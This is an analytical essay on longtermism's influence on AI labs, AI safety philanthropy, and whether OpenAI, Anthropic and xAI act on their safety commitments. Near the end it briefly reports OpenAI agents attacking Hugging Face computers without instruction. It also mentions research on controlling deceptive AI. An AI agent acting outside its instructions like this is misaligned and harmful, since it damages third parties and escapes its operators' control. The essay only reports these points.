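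Altman's colleagues weren't sure about his motives either. In September 2017, during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Musk in an email published by Internal Tech Emails. They told Musk he had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", even though he said he didn't want to control AGI. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had influenced their own decisions. People exaggerate during negotiations, but Brockman and Sutskever were insiders writing privately, and they criticised themselves too, so their email is better evidence of ambition than the founders' public remarks.

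Altman made the strongest claim for the influence of longtermist writing in February 2023, when he posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If this is true, Yudkowsky was the decisive influence, rather than Bostrom. But Altman was writing in public, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, about someone who was by then one of his fiercest critics. He may have enjoyed crediting Yudkowsky with what Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent. At least his claim about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's and Hagey's accounts.

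A reader of Altman's blog post might reasonably start with a 50 per cent chance that *Superintelligence* made a difference to OpenAI's founding. Under the same invented odds as in the earlier smoking-gun example, a complete search that found no document crediting the book would lower the chance to about 39 per cent. The released emails are far from complete, so finding no such document in them should lower it less.

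Musk would probably have supported a rival to DeepMind even if Bostrom had never written his book, since he had tried to buy DeepMind before the book came out. Altman might also have started an AI lab without the book, but it seems less likely that he would have made the lab a nonprofit with a safety rule and a board that could block dangerous releases. The book more plausibly influenced the kind of organisation they founded than their decision to found one.

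### Did the warnings speed up the race?

If writing about superintelligence helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI, the people most afraid of superintelligence may have brought it closer. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that competing developers might neglect safety to finish first. Within eighteen months of the book's publication, two of its readers, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had co-founded OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind.

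Warnings about superintelligence could encourage people to build it. To frighten readers, a writer first has to convince them that someone could build superintelligence and that it would be powerful enough to decide humanity's future. An ambitious reader who believes this has a strong reason to want to build it himself, particularly if he distrusts whoever is currently ahead. Each founder can sincerely think that he is making the world safer by starting a lab, but the founders can't all be the most trustworthy, and every new lab puts the existing ones under more time pressure.

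Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by getting the best researchers onto a single team. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, and Mallaby compares its effect on believers in a singleton to the serpent's arrival in Eden. The race became much more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, AI companies had generally been cautious about releasing new models. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, within months, and Hassabis described the situation to Mallaby as "wartime".

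Still, much of this might have happened without the warnings. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition program that did so well in 2012 that large companies began competing to hire AI researchers. Google researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Google and Facebook would have had the money, the staff and a commercial reason to continue even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing. Anthropic had already built a product like ChatGPT when the rumour spread, so OpenAI may have brought chatbots to the public only a little sooner. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and without it they might not have started a company.

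The LessWrong reviewer isn't persuaded by Mallaby's view that a race was more or less inevitable. He points out that rival governments have managed to limit nuclear weapons. He also thinks Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China, though people now often cite China to justify it.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think the outcome was good, or at least better than the alternative. They argue that AGI would otherwise have come from financial firms or from large companies with no particular interest in safety. They also argue that someone might have built it a few years later with much more computing power, so that its abilities jumped more suddenly. The first argument looks weaker than it did in 2015, because Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft became OpenAI's main partner, although the people running the labs had at least heard the warnings.

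If the founding of OpenAI brought superintelligence forward by two years, a safety field of about 1,100 people, the size it had reached by 2025, would lose roughly 2,200 person-years of research. However, much of the field's growth came after ChatGPT made the danger easier to imagine, so without OpenAI there might have been more time for safety research but fewer people doing it.

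## How much money have longtermist donors put into AI, and who are they?

Charitable funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money should come through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Neither is among the executives known for praising *Superintelligence* or *What We Owe the Future*.

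Several large donors have also bought shares in AI companies. The table lists these investments separately from gifts to safety charities because an investment can make the donor richer and also funds more powerful AI.

| Donor | Gifts | Investments in AI companies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Main source of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 | Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 | Powerful AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready |
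| Jaan Tallinn | About $35 million through his fund in 2025 | An early stake in DeepMind; led Anthropic's first round, worth $124 million | The long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life |
| Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper, in 2021 | None known | Set no conditions |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | About $160 million committed in 2022, only partly for AI | About $500 million in Anthropic | Improving the long-term future |
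| Elon Musk | $10 million promised in 2015 and $4 million given in 2021 | A stake in DeepMind, later his own company xAI | In 2015, the warnings of AI researchers |

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The foundation has no staff, so the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The $5 billion covers all their causes, and Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare. Strong longtermists would find that mix hard to justify, so the couple's giving better fits a weaker form of longtermism, or no particular view of the far future.

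Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third of the total.

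The grants have grown too. A new research organisation called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is getting $160 million, more than twenty times what all 37 teams shared in the 2015 competition. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive, is getting over $70 million for two years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, as much as Musk promised in total in 2015, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation about it.

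The head of this programme gives two reasons for the hurry, neither of which depends on concern for people in the far future. First, many experts now think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the head's own forecast has shortened too, because of better coding agents and the AI companies' rapid growth in revenue. Second, Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field, and wants charities to be big enough by then to use the money well.

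### Tallinn's gifts and investments

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019. The fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running survey of donors on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its stated purpose, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, is the most plainly longtermist of any donor in the table. Tallinn also wants governments to restrict AI with speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

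Tallinn's total giving is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles information from other sources, lists his giving as over $51 million in 2024 and over $150 million in his lifetime. These totals deserve some caution, because the site also lists Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending on AI safety as about $50 million, less than a third of the funder's own figure.

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) reported that this first made him fear that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Longterm Wiki instead traces his commitment to Yudkowsky's influence in 2009, the year before DeepMind began. If that date is right, the investment can't have started his worry, though seeing the company's progress might well have made it worse. Either way, he was worried years before Musk posted about *Superintelligence*, and he had co-founded two institutes to study such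 dangers before Musk gave the field any money.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. All four are now behind organisations that fund AI safety research, so the company's first backers and the field's donors were largely the same small group.

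A man who wants speed limits on AI helped start an AI company, Anthropic. He could reasonably have thought that someone would build powerful AI anyway and that Anthropic would be more careful than most. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015. In both cases, starting another company risked speeding up the race.

### Buterin's unexpected fortune

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. At that value, it would be several times larger than everything Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024.

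Buterin apparently didn't intend to give nearly that much. Most of the gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke coin, and he expected the institute to turn it into only $10 million to $25 million, according to Blocklr's *Vitalik Buterin Reveals How Shiba Inu Tokens Became a $1B AI Policy*. Blocklr is not a strong source, but his expectation was sensible. Selling a large share of a thinly traded coin pushes its price down, so the seller can receive far less than the coins were worth on paper. If the account is right, Buterin was willing to give perhaps $25 million to reduce existential risk, and the rest came from a boom in joke coins.

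Buterin's gift nevertheless changed the Future of Life Institute, which put most of it into an endowment. In 2024 the institute spent $17 million but raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to its *Finances* page for that year. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its *Finances* page for 2025 calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says that he has no role in its decisions. Musk paid for the institute's first grants, but it now refuses money from any company trying to build AGI, and names his SpaceXAI as an example.

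### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Of these donors, Bankman-Fried had the closest personal connection to a longtermist author. MacAskill met him when Bankman-Fried was a student and encouraged him to earn a lot of money to give away. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support work on improving the long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI, pandemic prevention and other causes, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024.

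FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after using its customers' money to cover losses at Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised. Some researchers lost salaries they had counted on. Charities that had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would ask for it back, since FTX owed its customers billions.

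The fall of FTX also hurt the movement's reputation, at least among its own members. In a Rethink Priorities survey of effective altruists in December 2022, more than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, though most still trusted its organisations. The survey probably understates the damage, because people who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer. The press also linked the movement to the fraud. Fortune's (2022) report on Musk's charity that month introduced effective altruism as a cause that Bankman-Fried had "heavily promoted".

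AI safety funding recovered after FTX collapsed, with most of the new money coming from other donors. Funding in 2026 should be more than ten times what the Future Fund had committed, though nobody can say how much larger the field would be if FTX had been an honest and successful business.

### The stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was about three times as large as the Future Fund's commitments. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX invested $500 million in 2021 and held about 7.8 per cent of the company. FTX supplied most of the $580 million raised in the round, Anthropic's second, which Bankman-Fried led. Anthropic did not announce it until April 2022.

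In early 2024, a bankruptcy court let FTX's estate sell its Anthropic shares. The estate arranged to sell two-thirds of its stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. FTX had paid roughly $333 million for those shares, so the estate made a profit of about $550 million. The largest buyer was an investment company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, which bought nearly $500 million worth, and others included the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity, according to court documents cited in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

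The proceeds went to the estate, which had to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. If Bankman-Fried had kept the stake and honoured his promises, it might have become the largest pool of longtermist money. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion in January 2026. Even if later funding rounds had halved his 7.8 per cent share, it would have been worth about $14 billion.

Anthropic kept the $500 million regardless of who ended up with the shares, and in 2022 that was a large sum for a year-old company. Much larger sums came in the autumn of 2023, when Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google, which had already invested, promised up to $2 billion. By then both could see the value of chatbots, and Anthropic had built one. The man who invested the $500 million cared about the long-term future, and the money turned out to be other people's. Anthropic might have found other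 investors in 2022, but it would probably have grown more slowly without him.

### Musk's tax returns after 2022

Musk had already made small gifts to longtermist causes when he wrote in August 2022 that MacAskill's book was a "close match" for his philosophy. His foundation had given $4 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, out of roughly $160 million in grants. Several charities the foundation funded said their main contact there was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player active in effective altruism. But Fortune found "few obvious signs" that the movement had affected Musk's giving.

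The book doesn't appear to have changed that. The foundation's tax returns list its grants by name, and those for 2023 and 2024, the two full years after his post, include no longtermist charities. The 2023 *Form 990-PF* shows $236.6 million in grants, including about $137 million to The Foundation, a charity Musk set up to run schools, and $54 million to the X Prize Foundation for a competition to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2024 the total doubled to $474.3 million, of which about $370 million went to the same school charity, according to the Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF*. The rest went mainly to hospitals, disaster relief, food banks and education. He gave $1.4 million to GiveDirectly, which is popular with effective altruists but gives cash to poor families today rather than working on the far future.

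The information for 2022 is less complete. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022*, Musk's foundation gave away $160 million that year, and four recipients got 92 per cent of it, with the largest share going to the new school charity. The other major awards included grants for Ukraine relief and sea turtle rehabilitation.

Some of the money from Musk's foundation could have reached longtermists without the foundation's returns showing it. The foundation put $60 million over 2023 and 2024 into Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds. A donor pays into such a fund and recommends charities later, and the foundation's return doesn't show which ones. The foundation also gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1.5 million for unspecified research. Together these grants were less than 9 per cent of the $711 million the foundation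 gave in the two years.

American foundations must generally give away 5 per cent of their assets each year. Inside Philanthropy reported that Musk's foundation had fallen $234 million behind by the end of 2022. At the end of 2024 it still had to distribute nearly $394 million over the following year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A convinced longtermist in Musk's position could have become one of the largest donors to AI safety with money his foundation was legally required to give away anyway.

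Musk might answer that SpaceX and xAI do more for humanity's future than any charity could, which would fit his remarks about Mars and consciousness. But it would also mean that his praise of MacAskill's book led to no visible support for the causes MacAskill recommends.

### Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors may be people who got rich from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so the pledge would be worth about $21 billion. That estimate did not account for Anthropic's $350 billion valuation, which was nearly double the previous one and could bring the pledge close to $40 billion. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company has matched some of those pledges.

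Dario Amodei explained the pledge by warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He was worried about inequality among people alive now or soon, so the founders may spend much of the money on causes other than existential risk. In June, Fortune (2026) reported the pledge again in an article about the Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that pays people to work at nonprofits. The programme suggests that the company's charity could be broad.

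A pledge is also much less certain than a gift, because the founders' wealth is mostly in shares whose price could fall and nothing seems to legally bind them to give. In the best-known precedent, the Giving Pledge, only 36 per cent of the original signatories who have died are thought to have met their promise to give away half their fortune.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has promised a similar amount, $25 billion, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which covers ways to get more benefit from AI and reduce its risks. It announced this in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI says the first $1 billion or more, to be spent over about a year from early 2026, will also cover jobs and community programmes. The funder bulletin guesses that $250 million of the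 foundation's 2026 spending will go to AI safety, after nothing in 2025. Even that amount includes spending on cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

### Set against $725 billion

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the most complete recent picture of AI safety philanthropy. Its figures are partly guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
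| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | At least $50 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

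The totals are simple sums, so they count some money twice when funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million rather than $400 million, perhaps because it leaves out some policy grants. The Longview estimate for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute's grants. These problems don't change the rough size of the total, and they are far too small to explain the growth from 2025 to 2026.

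Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. A year's AI safety philanthropy, at $1.8 billion, equals about 0.25 per cent of that. In 2025, when the companies spent $410 billion, the figure was about 0.13 per cent.

Donors can't outspend the companies, or match what they can pay for researchers and computing power. The ratio is a much weaker guide to whether safety research has enough money. The companies' spending includes data centres for ordinary cloud services, and they employ their own safety researchers, whom philanthropy doesn't fund. Some of the grants in the 2026 total will also last two or three years. Good research ideas cost less than data centres, and Coefficient Giving says it is held back mainly by a lack of staff time, not money.

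The effect of a gift or investment also depends on its timing. The $124 million that Tallinn's group put into Anthropic in 2021 helped create one of the world's leading AI companies, though it equals only about an hour and a half of the four companies' planned spending in 2026. Musk's $10 million paid for the first formal grant competition in AI safety, when almost nobody else was offering money. The same amount today is one grant among many. Early money can also do lasting harm, and people who think Anthropic has made the AI race more dangerous have reason to see the 2021 investment as unusually harmful for its size.

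### Endorsers and donors

The executives who praised longtermist books are mostly not the people who paid for AI safety research. Gates recommended *Superintelligence* twice, but neither he nor his foundation is among the funders in the bulletin. Altman, Shear and Wong aren't either, although the foundation that controls Altman's company is. Musk is the main exception. His known gifts to the Future of Life Institute total $14 million if he paid all he promised, but Coefficient Giving committed 25 times as much in August 2026. He also gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a nonprofit, but that money went to building AI as well as making it safe.

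Bankman-Fried was the only person who both promoted longtermism very publicly and gave it a great deal of money, and his case shows the danger of relying on such a donor. When his company FTX collapsed, the movement lost his money and much of the respect he had helped it win.

The larger and steadier donors mostly came to the subject through people who already worked on it. Tallinn knew Yudkowsky, while Moskovitz and Tuna hired specialists, some of them from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes. Longtermist writing probably influenced this money by shaping the people who advised the donors, but there is little sign that Musk's or Gates's recommendations influenced it.

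## Do companies led or funded by people who hold these views act on them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up time and money for safety, but each has also dropped a promise that might have required it to give up much more. Musk came closer than any other executive to endorsing longtermism, but his company xAI has a weaker safety record than OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company guided by concern for existential risk should be willing to fall behind its rivals, spend money on safety work that earns nothing, and adopt rules that its investors can't override. If the future lasts a billion years, the arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" justifies a six-week delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about one in nine billion.

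Competition makes the decision harder, because if a careful lab delays for longer than its lead, a careless rival will overtake it, which may leave everyone less safe. This argument is reasonable, but a company can also use it to excuse almost anything it wanted to do for money. The best evidence of whether companies act on these views therefore comes from decisions in which safety and profit clearly conflicted.

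### A board seat for Open Philanthropy

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, nearly as much as Musk gave OpenAI in total. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work there with one other director.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. The blogger Hoffman criticized the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. When a reader suggested that Open Philanthropy simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI and could find nobody else able to use that much, Hoffman replied that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's own explanation.

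Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI listed the remaining directors as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, so Karnofsky, a funder worried about existential risk, held one of four seats when the company published its charter that April. It is hard to say what he changed, because directors rarely leave a record of what they prevented.

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises, unusually for a technology company, that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified. "Value-aligned" was a common expression among effective altruists, so its use suggests their influence but doesn't prove it.

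### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six board members voted to remove him: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman himself and Brockman, who sided with him.

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. McCauley was a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The board would have split three to three if either had sided with Altman, so his dismissal probably depended on people from the movement.

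The directors who dismissed Altman may not have acted on the movement's ideas. Sutskever, who was not known as an effective altruist, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He confirmed this in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, attributed it to a loss of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. That finding calls for some caution because OpenAI commissioned the review after Altman's return and published only the summary.

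The dispute over Altman's honesty was partly about safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When executives warned her that firing Altman could destroy the company, she reportedly replied that this might be consistent with its mission. That would be easier to say for someone who feared a badly run AI company more than a bankrupt one. On the present evidence, effective altruism helps explain who was on the board and how much damage they were prepared to risk, but Altman's behaviour towards the board better explains why they fired him.

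Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Toner and McCauley left the board. Microsoft had no vote, and the nonprofit's directors had the legal right to put the mission before investors. They used that right but lost, because they could not run an AI company without its staff or its main supplier of computing power.

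### What the restructuring kept and removed

OpenAI next tried to reduce the nonprofit's control over the business. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI said it made this decision after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so public officials deserve some credit for keeping a safeguard that the company's founders designed.

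OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Its nonprofit parent kept 26 per cent of the shares, the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, according to the Longterm Wiki page OpenAI Foundation. Formally, investors still can't override the nonprofit. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The new structure also removed the cap on investors' profits.

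The written promises got weaker too. In its first tax filings, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a step towards prosperity for everyone. OpenAI's charter committed it to stepping aside for a safer competitor, but Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that the new principles no longer mention this. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he presents this as a prediction rather than a commitment.

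OpenAI dropped the promise from its principles at about the time it might have begun to matter. By April 2026 investors valued Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, at about as much as OpenAI. Anthropic's own timeline put recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, in early 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. OpenAI could reply that it was just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic didn't qualify, and nobody outside OpenAI could make it show its reasoning.

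### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, and they were closer to effective altruism than OpenAI's founders had been. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025. Many of Anthropic's first investors also donated to AI safety.

Anthropic's leaders have since kept their distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, criticised AI "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He still took the danger seriously, writing in the same essay that the world was much closer to it than in 2023. After FTX collapsed, a company seeking government contracts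 and ordinary customers had good commercial reasons to avoid the effective altruism label, whatever its founders believed.

Dario Amodei's account of his motives doesn't rely on future generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he trained as a biologist because of diseases that had affected him and his family, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments. He soon had fears about AI as well as hopes.

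Anthropic's main safeguard against its investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The five trustees own no shares, and a special class of stock lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The first trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who then ran the American charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. But as Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trust doesn't seem to have faced a crisis like the one at OpenAI.

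### The race to the top

Amodei uses the idea of a "Race to the Top" to defend building dangerous technology. If an engineer joins Anthropic because of a safety practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the engineer to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

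Some evidence supports his theory. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, in which it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the change was meant to avoid slowing development. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would have most hurt its competitive position.

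Anthropic made a much more expensive decision in the same month when it refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Desmarais reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so Anthropic recovered part of the cost. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over a principle, but the principle concerned military use rather than extinction.

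The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the theory itself. Thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices, but by racing it also encourages them to race, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are far from good enough for superintelligence. The disagreement depends mostly on how hard superintelligence is to control. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk "very small" and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would find out it was wrong.

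### xAI, the company of a man who signed a pause letter

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said AGI seemed certain to happen, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much about the outcome. He also didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", according to Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*. He thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", presumably because it would find humanity interesting enough to preserve.

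Altman had used the first of Musk's reasons to persuade him to back OpenAI in 2015, and Musk expressed the same fear of a single dominant lab in private emails in 2016, so his reasons are more credible than an excuse invented for the launch. But a six-month pause for the leading labs would also have given a newcomer time to catch up, so his signing the letter is consistent with both sincere concern and business interest.

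xAI's later conduct is more revealing, because by then Musk had a company of his own to restrain. It began as a benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit, and gave up that status by May 2024. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without the safety report that leading companies normally publish at release. It produced one the following month, after researchers at rival labs had complained.

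At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers wanted to question an expert witness about the risk of human extinction, and one told the court, "We all could die." Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the expert's evidence. She said it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field, The Indian Express reported. She made the remark to the lawyers before the jury came in, according to AP, and it had no bearing on the verdict. When OpenAI's side asked Musk why he had not made his AI company, xAI, a charity, he said, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial." That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose by becoming a for-profit company.

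### "Dario is right"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow its progress so that safety work could keep up. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at the AI company Hugging Face that they had not been told to attack. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reported that Amodei feared a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and having companies and governments coordinate the pace of development.

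Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because, he said, models then were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in any significant way, so there was little to learn from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two before the most dangerous systems arrive could greatly reduce the risk, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and shared an earlier interview in which he suggested that rival companies test each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". In July, he had proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

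Altman made a specific promise, while Musk's three words didn't commit xAI to anything. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting, The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that neither man had defended the idea after President Trump rejected it two days later. Other critics suspected a cartel, because an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies.

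### After the essay

The four companies whose leaders took part in this exchange have behaved quite differently since.

| Company | Restraint since the essay | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, began a 14-day waiting rule and let in outside evaluators | New models in September, October and November, and a record share sale |
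| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, ruled out a share sale in 2026 and published data on its progress | New versions of its Astra and Sol models in November |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable delay known | A workplace agent in October and a new Gemini model in November |
| xAI | No comparable delay known | Grok remains on sale |

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work wasn't ready. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*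 (2026).

Outsiders can't check the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism but also gives some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Investors weren't alarmed, although index funds had to buy the shares that day and readers of the prospectus already knew about the delay.

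The six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. At that rate, progress that used to take twelve months takes six, or seven and a half with the delay. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the loss is less than six weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged makes the work harder to check.

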